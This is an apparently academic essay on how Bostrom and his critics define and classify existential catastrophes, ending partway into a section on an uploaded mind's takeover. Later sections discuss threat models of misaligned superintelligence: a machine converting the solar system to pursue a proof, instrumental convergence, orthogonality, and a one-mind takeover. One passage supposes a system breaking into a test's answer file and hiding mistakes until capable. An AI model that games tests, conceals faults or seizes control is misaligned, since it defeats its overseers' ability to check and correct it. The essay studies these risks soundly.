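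The case for calling such a future a catastrophe is mostly arithmetic. Bostrom supposes that at least a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives. He estimates that if humans spread through the reachable universe, there could be at least 10³⁴ years of life in biological bodies. If humanity stayed on Earth, it would realize only about one ten-quadrillionth of that. Even if humans had only a one-in-a-million chance of spreading that far, nearly all the expected years of life would depend on that chance.

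These figures matter a great deal to a totalist, who adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. They matter much less to someone who thinks value has a low upper limit, since a billion years of good lives on Earth might come close to that limit.

### When descendants stop being *Homo sapiens*

The biological species concept defines a species roughly as a group whose members can breed with one another. Suppose a genetic treatment gave people three hundred years of healthy life, but they could have children only with others who had taken it. After a few generations, biologists might classify them as a new species. They could still speak our languages, love their children and argue about politics, and their inability to breed with us would seem minor.

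This is why Bostrom leaves *Homo sapiens* out of his definition in the 2013 paper. He sees no reason to think that biologists' species boundaries mark out what is valuable. If our descendants evolved or altered themselves into another species, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and it might be very desirable. Whether the change is good depends on what they become, and the more fertile, less intelligent species in his 2002 paper would be a change for the worse.

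He then suggests, more boldly, that permanently ruling out all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. That would be true only if altered beings could live much better lives than ours, or live in much greater numbers, and if the ban lasted forever.

Suppose ordinary humans develop every feasible technology, settle all the stars they can reach and permanently forbid anyone to enhance the human body or mind. The two papers classify this outcome differently. By the 2002 definition it is a crunch, because these humans can never become posthuman. In the 2013 paper, a civilization can be technologically mature without using all its technologies, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. These humans have therefore probably not stagnated, although it is debatable whether they "could" deploy enhancements under an unbreakable ban. The outcome would instead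 be a flawed realization if the ban wasted most of the possible value.

Bostrom's figures suggest that it might be an existential catastrophe if humans never advanced. He estimates at least 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life if future minds run mainly on computers. The 10³⁴ years available to biological humans are one part in 10²⁰ of that. A totalist who valued both kinds of life equally would have to call even a universe full of happy humans a catastrophe. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the totalist's way of counting.

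| Future | Does *Homo sapiens* survive? | Class in 2002 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live in farming villages until the Earth becomes uninhabitable | Yes | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| Ordinary humans settle the stars and ban enhancement for ever | Yes | Crunch | Flawed realization, if the ban wastes most of the possible value |
| Descendants who can't breed with us live longer and better lives | No | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
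| Descendants become more fertile and permanently less intelligent | No | Crunch | Permanent stagnation, or extinction if they lose the capacity for language and culture |

The last entry depends on a footnote in which Bostrom takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Descendants who lost that capacity would no longer count as intelligent life, even if billions of them were alive.

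### From the human species to Earth-originating life

Greaves arrives at a similar boundary by correcting the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If humans lasted as long as physics allowed, their end wouldn't be a catastrophe in any sense that could affect our decisions, so she specifies that the extinction must be premature.

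Greaves then changes "human species" to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", where sentient beings are those capable of experience. In her account, humans are special among the animals now on Earth for two reasons. They have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence has let them develop technology, multiply, raise their standard of living and gain a realistic prospect of settling space. Our evolved descendants might have the same properties, and so might artificial intelligence or even a competitor species with the right mutations. If any of these replaced us, it need not be a catastrophe.

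The words "on Earth" are also a problem. If everyone had moved to other planets and was thriving there, an empty Earth would be no catastrophe, because it doesn't matter in itself where people live. But without those words, the definition would wrongly exclude the extinction of all life from Earth if unrelated aliens were flourishing in a distant galaxy. Greaves solves both problems by referring to where the life came from. Her revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

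This still covers only extinction, and Greaves wants to include disasters that people survive. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In another, an oppressive world government keeps most future people in very poor conditions. She also includes extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, even if it doesn't make humanity die out sooner.

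Greaves has some sympathy with the objection that "existential" is the wrong word for disasters that don't end anyone's existence, but suggests that the word might refer to the existence of a flourishing future.

### Who belongs to "humanity"

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) treats Bostrom's looser phrase from 2002, a danger to "humankind as a whole", as a second definition alongside the formal one. Torres argues that each definition gives the wrong answer in a case where the other gives the right one.

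Torres imagines that over millions of years humans evolve into *Gedanken experimentus*, a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species. If an existential catastrophe is the end of *Homo sapiens*, this change counts as one. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. In the Problem of Bad Extinction, enhanced copies of a religious extremist's uploaded mind kill everyone else, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life survives and fulfils its potential, at least by a transhumanist measure, so the formal definition seems to imply that no existential catastrophe occurred.

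Torres also asks whether chimpanzees are intelligent life. If they outlived us after a long volcanic winter, would Earth-originating intelligent life have survived? Bostrom's 2013 footnote suggests not, since chimpanzees can't develop science or technology. But the word "capable" in the footnote is open to interpretation. People who lived fifty thousand years ago had no science but could presumably have learned it, and the distant descendants of chimpanzees might be able to learn it even though chimpanzees can't.

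Torres tentatively proposes defining an existential risk as one that threatens either the present population or any future population we care about. The arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* would then not be a catastrophe, because we would presumably care about that species, but the deaths of the extremist's victims would be one, because they belong to the present population. This definition gives the answers Torres wants, but only because it depends on who "we" are and whom we happen to care about.

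In *The Precipice*, Ord instead says that if we somehow give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, quotes him on both points in a post about the definition.

Bostrom, Greaves and Ord would therefore count different successors as humanity. A brilliant machine that built cities and did science but could never be swayed by a moral argument would count as humanity in Bostrom's sense, but apparently not in Ord's. If it replaced us and wasted the future, both would call that a catastrophe, although Bostrom would class it as a flawed realization and Ord could say that humanity had ended. If the machine filled the future with good lives for other creatures, the two might disagree about whether a catastrophe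 had occurred.

### An intelligent species that evolves after us

A species not descended from humans is harder to classify. Suppose a disease kills every human, and forty million years later the descendants of some other animal build cities and telescopes. Read literally, the definition seems to imply that Earth-originating intelligent life has disappeared and come back, perhaps with as much potential as before.

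Bostrom still counts our extinction as an existential catastrophe. He thinks a new intelligent species might evolve during the billion or so years that the Earth may remain habitable, but that this is "very far from certain". It would be less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. And the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value, since intelligence alone doesn't guarantee them.

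These are good reasons to fear extinction in advance, but they don't explain why it should still count as a catastrophe if the new species did evolve and turned out to be admirable. Bostrom settles this by stipulation, since his 2013 definition counts even a benign extinction of humanity as a catastrophe. But he defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which seems to include the new species. To get the answer he wants, we have to read that phrase more narrowly, as meaning humans and any intelligent beings that descend from them or that they make.

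Bostrom evidently had the narrower meaning in mind. Convergence Analysis quotes a 2009 paper in which he says that the fate of a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity", and recommends the phrase "humanity or its descendants" for this reason. It also points out that a new intelligent species could evolve on Earth after humans had moved elsewhere rather than gone extinct. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would then cover two unrelated kinds of life.

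The post considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of potential for value in the universe as a whole. It rejects this definition because the death of everyone on Earth might not qualify if enough moral agents existed elsewhere. If the definition stays tied to humanity, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because unrelated beings could make good use of the resources we left behind. The post accepts this drawback, partly to stay consistent with the established definitions.

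A definition that gives no weight to species can still give weight to descent, for a practical reason. We may be able to influence the values of the beings we raise or build, but we would have little influence over animals that evolved intelligence after we died out. That makes our descendants more useful to plan for, though it doesn't show that their lives would be worth more.

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how likely a new species is. In notes on Greaves's paper posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about how to do the most good, one reader estimated the chance that nothing would replace us. The reader imagined that humans died out in a repeat of the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and made these assumptions:

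- Without further disasters, the wait for a new intelligent, sentient species would follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 66 million years.
- Mass extinctions of this size would also be 66 million years apart on average, so the next one would be as likely to come before the new species as after it.
- Because the new species would have only a 50% chance of coming first, the average wait would double to 132 million years.
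- The Earth would remain habitable for a billion years.

The chance that no such species evolved in time would then be

e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005

or, more precisely, 0.0513%. The reader also expected the new species to be roughly as good as humans. If all this is right, human extinction in such a disaster would almost never mean the permanent loss of intelligent life from Earth.

The doubling doesn't follow. With an exponential distribution, a process that has run for fifty million years without success is no closer to succeeding than it was at the start, so a disaster that sends it back to the beginning makes no difference. The average wait should stay at 66 million years, which reduces the chance of failure to about 0.00003%. But the fact that a reset makes no difference shows how unrealistic the distribution is, since evolution builds on earlier steps and a mass extinction could undo many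 of them.

The average wait is a bigger problem. Evolution took 66 million years to produce humans after the dinosaurs died, but that is a single case, and we were bound to observe it however unlikely it was, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody to observe them. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom similarly warns about drawing conclusions from our own evolutionary history. If the true average were ten billion years, the chance that no intelligent species evolved within a billion years would be about 90%. The dinosaurs lived for roughly 165 million years and, as far as anyone knows, never built a civilization. If the average wait were 132 million years, a period that long would produce an intelligent species about 70% of the time, so the lack of a dinosaur civilization is only mild evidence against that estimate.

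Bostrom also warns in the 2013 paper that when someone calculates a tiny probability, the chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning may be much larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the forum model is badly wrong and, if it is, a 50% chance that no intelligent species would evolve. The overall chance that none would evolve is then at least 5%, about a hundred times the original estimate.

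Accepting the estimate would also create a problem for Greaves's test, which compares the loss from an event with the loss from extinction. If a species as good as ours were almost certain to replace us, the loss from extinction would be very small, and quite minor setbacks might then count as existential catastrophes. Anyone who accepted the estimate would need to compare losses with something other than extinction.

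### Does the definition assume transhumanism?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to classing two very different futures together as worst-case outcomes for humanity. In one, nuclear war soon kills everyone. In the other, people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

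Two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. But someone following maxipok would have no reason to prefer the billion peaceful years to the war.

Cremer and Kemp criticize the approach they call techno-utopian, which combines utilitarianism and transhumanism with longtermism, the view that the distant future should be among our main moral concerns. In the 2024 edition, they argue that this approach doesn't represent the values of most people, which is a problem for a field whose researchers often speak about humanity as a whole. They also call it undemocratic, because it fits the interests of elites who themselves contribute to the risks.

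Part of their evidence is a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which received 760 responses. Ninety percent of respondents were male, and their median age was between 30 and 33. These figures are some evidence of who joined one organization, but much weaker evidence of how many other people would like longer lives or better memories if they could have them.

The charge is easier to support as a claim about the field's history. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe three waves of research on existential risk and say that the first had an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Someone who rejects that worldview could still find the concept of existential risk useful, but would probably want to leave out the crunches.

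The literary critics Josh Schuster and Derek Woods attack the verdict on crunches more directly in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They are astonished that anyone could regard "merely remaining human" as a kind of existential threat. In their view, Bostrom turns a splendid posthuman future from a possibility into an obligation. They also object to the word "plateau", and recall that Picasso reportedly said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, "We have invented nothing." A society could stop developing new technology and still have much to discover in art, ethics and its relationship with nature.

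That is a fair objection to measuring all progress by technology, but Bostrom may not regard remaining human as a failure in itself. A crunch occurs only if people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman, so those who stay as they are for ten thousand years while keeping their options open haven't suffered one. The objection is much stronger when people have thought it over carefully and want to stay human for good.

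Schuster and Woods are also troubled that the definition of existential catastrophe excludes genocides and world wars. Bostrom calls even the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he also says that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable or unimportant. Even so, a classification that excludes the Holocaust but includes a contented world without new technology will seem perverse to anyone who takes it as a ranking of evils.

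Torres thinks no fact could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist might measure it by productivity, knowledge and growth. An anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, might say that humanity went wrong when it took up farming twelve thousand years ago, and could see the collapse of industrial civilization as a recovery.

Cremer and Kemp propose that some researchers study how humanity might die out or suffer a global catastrophe, while others consider whether extinction would be bad and what different forms of society are worth. People who disagree about posthumanity could then work together on preventing nuclear war. But anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing war and how much on preventing a permanent dictatorship would still have to make value judgments to compare the two.

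### Support from other moral views

Bostrom anticipates part of this criticism in the 2013 paper by arguing that people don't have to be utilitarians to care about existential risk. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast project shared across generations. The project includes the search for a fairer society and for knowledge, the development of art and cultural traditions, and our hopes for our grandchildren. Adams thinks we owe it some loyalty, and that its continuity matters as well as the quality of life at any one time.

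Bostrom offers several other reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. Many people have strong preferences that such a catastrophe would frustrate. Most of the world's population might support efforts to prevent one if they considered the matter carefully, so a democratic view would favour those efforts. We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Religious believers might think that God would be displeased if we destroyed his creation. If a small genocide is wrong and a larger one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong as well.

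All of these arguments support preventing human extinction, but they support the verdict on stagnation much less. A society that stops advancing but remains comfortable can still have grandchildren, pass on its traditions and seek justice, although it may have to give up some of its scientific ambitions. The democratic argument depends on what people would actually choose, and Cremer and Kemp deny that most people share the transhumanist vision. Some religious believers might object more to redesigning God's creation than to leaving it alone. Adams's emphasis on continuity could even count against becoming another species, if the change were sudden enough to break the connection between our descendants' projects and ours.

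Someone with no interest in enhancement has better reasons to worry about stagnation. Bostrom suggests that we may have a duty to help suffering wild animals, and with permanently limited technology we might never be able to do much for them. The sun's increasing brightness will also probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Anyone who wants humanity to last longer than that must hope that people learn to live somewhere else. They would need spacecraft and a suitable place to go, but they could remain *Homo sapiens*.

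## A superintelligence that pursues faulty goals

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence twice, once as a bang and once as a shriek. In the bang, people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, the machine takes over the world and carries out the goals its programmers mistakenly gave it. Bostrom describes the shriek in only one sentence and doesn't explain how it differs from the bang, so both entries could describe the same machine.

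### How a request for a proof could destroy the solar system

Bostrom blames the disaster on programmers who mistakenly "elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". An agent wants a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal because it helps achieve something else. Later writers usually call these final goals and instrumental goals. A mathematician usually wants a proof for further reasons, such as understanding numbers better or showing the proof to colleagues. If programmers make finding the proof the machine's only supergoal, they leave those reasons out, and the machine has no reason to keep anyone alive.

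Bostrom cites an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for further analysis. Yudkowsky calls the scenario the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, after an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. In his version, the machine converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute. The idea may be older, since the Alignment Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

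The proof is only a subgoal for the programmers, but they mistakenly make it the machine's supergoal. The machine correctly treats computing power as a subgoal, collecting it only because more of it improves the chance of finding a proof.

Yudkowsky also considered a machine that has good supergoals but fails to foresee what its plan would do to people. He thought this unlikely, because a machine clever enough to take the solar system apart could also notice that people live there. Even a simple check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect could prompt the machine to think harder before acting. He thought making the proof the machine's only supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". But he noticed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same thing, by taking something they valued as a means and trying to fix it in the machine as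 an end.

A joke from the same year illustrates the mistake. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Singurapture*, John Marlow suggested that the only way to get rid of some problems was to get rid of us. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". People want to solve problems mostly for the sake of people, so a solution that removes the people defeats the purpose.

A machine built to find a proof could convert the whole solar system for a very small gain in its chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that converting the Moon would give it a 99.99% chance of finding the proof, and converting everything else would raise this to 99.999%. A person would stop at the Moon, or well before it. A machine that cared only about the proof would continue, because this would raise its chance of success by 0.009 percentage points and it would place no value on the Earth. Yudkowsky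 argues that even an extremely small gain is reason enough for such a machine to convert everything, unless something in its goals counts against the conversion.

The same reasoning applies to many goals besides mathematics. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence, where agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, most agents with plans for the future have a reason to stay in existence so that they can help carry out those plans.

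### Why the calculating device may not be a bang

A bang is the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. The calculating device kills every human, but people on Earth built the machine that made it, and that machine is more intelligent than any of them. As long as that machine keeps running, Earth-originating intelligent life seems to have survived.

Bostrom meant his idea of existential risk to allow for kind and flourishing machines as successors to humanity. If machines can't be Earth-originating intelligent life because they aren't alive, then handing the future even to machines like these would be an extinction. *Existential risk*, an online encyclopedia article by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes a Future of Humanity Institute FAQ on such successors. According to the FAQ, humans might replace themselves with intelligent machines without an existential catastrophe,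 although it might be one if the "new life forms" had far worse lives than ours.

Another reply is that Bostrom was speaking loosely. His entry under bangs refers to a machine that annihilates "humankind". If a bang is the sudden end of humankind, the case of the calculating device counts as a bang, but so does every other sudden replacement of humans by machines, however good the machines are. This reading gives species membership the special weight that the formal definition avoids.

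The loss must therefore be mainly wasted potential. Matter and energy that could have supported billions of years of friendship, discovery and art go into a single calculation. The deaths of everyone alive would be an enormous evil in any case, but they alone don't determine whether the event meets the definition of an existential catastrophe.

A note in the 2002 paper gives this reading some support. In it, Bostrom says there is an extremely small chance that roughly human-level robots will exterminate us in a conventional war. He attaches the note to his list of shrieks, although a war that killed every human seems much more like a bang. He doesn't explain the placement, but perhaps he assumed the robots would carry on as Earth-originating intelligent life.

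Whether we classify an outcome as a bang or a shriek matters because only a shriek requires us to judge what the survivors' activities are worth. If we call the calculating device a bang, we can condemn it without considering whether endless calculation has any value, but the same reasoning would condemn a successor that we ought to welcome.

Listing one event in two places also inflates the total in Bostrom's direct method of estimating risk, which adds up the probabilities of different disasters. Suppose there is a 6% chance that a machine will kill everyone and keep running. Someone who listed that outcome under both bangs and shrieks would count it as 12%.

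Bloom and colleagues keep both entries but describe them differently. They list an "unfriendly AI" under bangs and a flawed friendly AI that misinterprets our values under shrieks. This sorts the machines by what their designers intended, which is a poor guide to the outcome. A machine designed to be kind might misunderstand kindness and kill everyone painlessly. If nobody had tried to make it kind, it might still leave people alone because killing them wasn't worth the effort.

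### Whether the machine counts as posthumanity

Calling the outcome a shriek is also a problem because a shriek requires some form of posthumanity. In note 7 of the 2002 paper, Bostrom defines posthumanity as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". This easily covers an enhanced person or an upload. A machine that programmers wrote from scratch does not fit well, because none of us became it and a single machine is hardly a society.

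Note 11, however, considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom calls that outcome a shriek unless the machine is too limited to count as posthumanity. This implies that a sufficiently capable machine would count, even if no human had turned into it.

Bostrom's note asks whether the outcome could be a "whimper", apparently by mistake for "crunch". The note belongs to the last entry in his list of crunches, and a whimper can't begin until a posthuman civilization has arisen. A crunch would need a machine too limited to be posthuman, and such a machine would rule out a whimper.

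Even with that correction, the two notes are consistent only if we read "become" broadly. "We" would have to mean humanity as a whole, and humanity would "become" whatever it gave rise to, as a family firm can become a large company after the family has left. This reading is reasonable and suits a definition based on Earth-originating intelligent life, but it makes "posthumanity" a strange name for a machine that has nothing in common with the people it killed.

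It is also hard to imagine a superintelligence limited enough for the crunch in note 11. Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A machine that could do little except watch people and stop them from building computers wouldn't meet that standard, though it might hold humanity back. The exception seems to apply mostly to powerful machines that aren't superintelligent.

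### Four things the machine might do

Suppose the machine kills everyone, finds its proof within a week and stops. Earth-originating intelligent life then ends with the machine, a few days after the last human dies. This is a bang whether or not the machine counts as posthumanity. If the machine took ten million years to find the proof, the end would hardly be sudden, and "shriek" would describe that period better.

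But a machine with a finite task wouldn't necessarily stop. Yudkowsky calls such a task a once-off goal, one that can't be undone once achieved. After the proof exists, the machine has no reason to prefer one action over another. He thought that it would most likely become inactive, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". A leftover subgoal of collecting computing power could keep it expanding long after the proof was finished. The same programming mistake might therefore cause a bang or a very different outcome, depending on what the machine does after it succeeds.

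If the machine kills everyone and runs forever, the outcome can't be a bang, since intelligent life survives, or a crunch, since human life doesn't. If the machine counts as posthumanity, the outcome is a shriek. If we follow note 7 strictly and deny that it counts, no posthuman society ever exists, so the outcome isn't a shriek or a whimper and falls outside all four classes. Yet it obviously meets the formal definition of an existential catastrophe, because it permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. This gap in the classification is a good reason to prefer the generous reading of "become".

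The machine might instead keep humans alive but confined. Perhaps its programmers told it to protect people, and it finds that people are safest in well-guarded towns without laboratories. Nobody can then ever become posthuman. By note 11, this is a shriek if the machine itself counts as posthumanity and a crunch if it doesn't, though the people in the towns live the same way in either case.

Finally, the machine might share some of its resources. It could keep 99% of the reachable universe for its calculations and leave the rest to humans, who would be free to enhance themselves and live as they like. If value is proportional to resources and the machine's share is worthless, a future that could have been worth 100 is then worth 1, and the outcome is a shriek. If the machine takes only 20%, the future is worth 80, which is a great loss but not an existential catastrophe by either threshold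 that Greaves suggests. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit might be satisfied even with the 1%, which would still contain a vast number of stars.

The human share would also have to be secure. A machine that gave human welfare no weight would respect the arrangement only while doing so served its goals better than breaking it. If there were an even chance that it would take everything back before people had done much with their share, the expected value of the 80 would fall to about 40, and the arrangement would count as a catastrophe under a 50% threshold.

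### The same outcomes in the 2013 classification

Bostrom's 2013 paper replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, which avoids the problem of what "we" could become. In note 14, he counts a sufficiently powerful machine civilization as technologically mature. The criterion is the civilization's capability, and its ancestry matters only in that it must originate on Earth.

| What the machine does | 2002, if it counts as posthumanity | 2002, if it doesn't | 2013, if it reaches maturity | 2013, if it never does |
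|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and soon stops | Bang | Bang | Flawed realization | Human extinction |
| Kills everyone and runs forever | Shriek | No class fits | Flawed realization | Permanent stagnation |
| Keeps humans alive but confined | Shriek | Crunch | Flawed realization | Permanent stagnation |
| Shares some resources with free humans | Shriek if little of the possible value results | Shriek if humans become posthuman but little value results | Flawed realization if little value results | Depends on whether humans reach maturity |

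A machine that could rebuild the solar system would probably be close to maturity, so most versions of the story count as flawed realizations. Even if a mature machine killed eight billion people and then switched itself off, the outcome wouldn't be "human extinction" in the 2013 sense, because that class covers only extinction before maturity and counts the machine as part of "humanity".

The new classification is more consistent than the old one, but it still depends on a value judgment. A machine that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with splendid lives would also be technologically mature. To classify it differently from the calculating device, we have to decide that splendid lives are worth more than the digits of a calculation. Few people would hesitate to say so, but they might be less sure about a machine that spent its time on mathematics it found beautiful, especially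 if nobody could tell whether it experienced anything.

### Why intelligence doesn't make a successor worthy

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that we can't count on a machine to find something better to do with the solar system just because it is much wiser than us. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other.

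Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. More of this skill would help an agent plan how to cure malaria or how to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, but it doesn't determine which goal the agent pursues.

We may find it hard to accept that a superintelligence could have goals very unlike ours, because all the intelligent beings we know are human. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains had almost the same structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young, but a machine need not care about any of these.

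Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely or that programmers could easily give a machine whichever goal they chose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. He argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

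If a superintelligent successor can have a worthless goal, we can't conclude from its intelligence alone that it would use the future well. We would also have to know what it was trying to do and, if a small group of people had chosen its goals, what they wanted from it.

### Could a superintelligence reason its way to better goals?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for fearing AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports their objection that a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, but only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals, is compatible with any goal. Superintelligence is supposed to exceed human ability in virtually every domain, including ethics. A machine that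 was better at ethics than any philosopher would surely realize that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

Häggström agrees that such a machine could think about its final goals and might sometimes do so, but he doubts that this would change them. To compare making paperclips with preserving ecosystems, the machine needs some standard, and its existing standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't rise above this narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never simply been to make paperclips, but must have been something more like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up.

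That answer is logically consistent, but it is less convincing as a prediction about real machines because it assumes that the machine has one clear final goal. Häggström himself suggests that humans change their aims partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A machine with similarly muddled goals might also change its aims. The change could be for better or worse, since people have reasoned their way into terrible causes as well as out of them.

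Müller and Cannon also complain that believers in the orthogonality thesis choose arbitrarily which thoughts the machine may have. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to win at the board game Go. If it can supposedly realize that killing all humans would improve its chances, they ask, why can't it realize that killing all humans has negative utility? Häggström replies that it can consider the idea without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is also false when doing so doesn't change the number of wins.

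This works only if "negative utility" has to be relative to the machine's own goal. A moral realist, who thinks there are objective moral facts, would say that killing everyone is bad whatever the machine wants, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this. Häggström concedes that moral realism leaves some questions open. He suggests more objective readings of the claim, such as that killing all humans would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering, but the machine could believe that and still not care about pleasure or suffering.

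The realist must therefore also assume that anyone who fully understands a moral fact will want to act on it. Bostrom replies that even if so, a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts fully. To show that someone can plan well without good sense, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who plans carefully for his own comfort but never cares about pain that will happen on a future Tuesday. We might call this preference irrational, but it needn't make the man any worse at planning.

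The reply does have a drawback. If a machine can be superintelligent while lacking something as important as moral understanding, then "superintelligence" covers less than the word suggests, which supports Müller and Cannon's complaint that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. But the machine would be no less dangerous, because if it were superb at engineering, strategy and persuasion, it could destroy us without being any good at ethics.

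*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the thesis on biological grounds for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence and values, and calls scenarios based on that assumption highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, nobody could attach just any goal to a finished intelligence, because its values would have shaped everything it knew.

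This objection counts more against the claim that intelligence and goals are independent than against the fear of a flawed successor. Even if every intelligence has many values, we may not share them. Evolution gave spiders and humans very different concerns, and a machine's training might give it concerns that its developers never intended. The objection does make arbitrary goals such as counting sand seem less likely. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but this is less obvious for large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

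Some agents would also have good reasons to change their goals. Häggström describes a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The stronger machine offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if its captive adopts the same goal, and threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the captive rewrites its goal.

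*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats cases that depend on the surroundings in this way as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, on which more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute a weak version, on which each combination is possible in some environment. The weak version is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. And in Häggström's story, the captive ends up caring about ecosystems only because its captor already did; if the captor had wanted staples, it would have produced a machine devoted to staples.

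### What tests of weaker systems can show

Developers and evaluators can look for unintended goals in AI systems long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that if mistakes like the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe were a serious danger, many harmless versions would appear in the laboratory first. If a system taking a programming test broke into the file containing the answers, this would show that a system can be skilled at a task without sharing the purpose of the people who set it. It wouldn't show that the system had a lasting final goal, since it might have misread the instructions or learned a trick that worked only in tests of that kind. It would be even weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would want, or of whether that system could take over. Finding no such failures would also prove little because, as Yudkowsky warned, a mistake could go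 unnoticed while the system was weak and emerge only once the system was clever enough to hide it.

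## One uploaded mind that takes over the world

The first shriek on Bostrom's 2002 list is a "take-over by a transcending upload". He assumes that people learn to upload minds before they can build AI as capable as a human. Someone might still hope that an upload would be a safer kind of superintelligence, because it begins with the goals of a particular person, while a machine programmed from scratch may have goals nobody intended. Bostrom mentions in passing that it could matter whether we reach superintelligence through uploading or through AI.

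In this scenario, scientists emulate one person's brain on a computer. They or the upload itself can then make the mind more intelligent by running it faster, giving it more computing resources or streamlining its architecture. At a thousand times normal speed, the upload would do almost three years of thinking in a day. It could spend some of that time designing a better version of itself, which would be even better at designing the next one.

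That process may or may not run away. If every redesign made the upload 10% more capable, it would be over a hundred times as capable after fifty redesigns. But if the first redesign added 10%, the second 5%, and each later one half as much as the last, its capability would never rise more than about 21% above where it started. Bostrom only asks us to imagine that the improvements become self-reinforcing beyond some point.

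They would also have to come suddenly. If they took twenty years, other people could upload themselves and catch up. But if they came within a week, one mind would be superhuman while everyone else was still at roughly human level. It might use that advantage to invent powerful new technologies, and could then probably stop anyone else from uploading if it wanted to.

### Why Bostrom calls it a shriek

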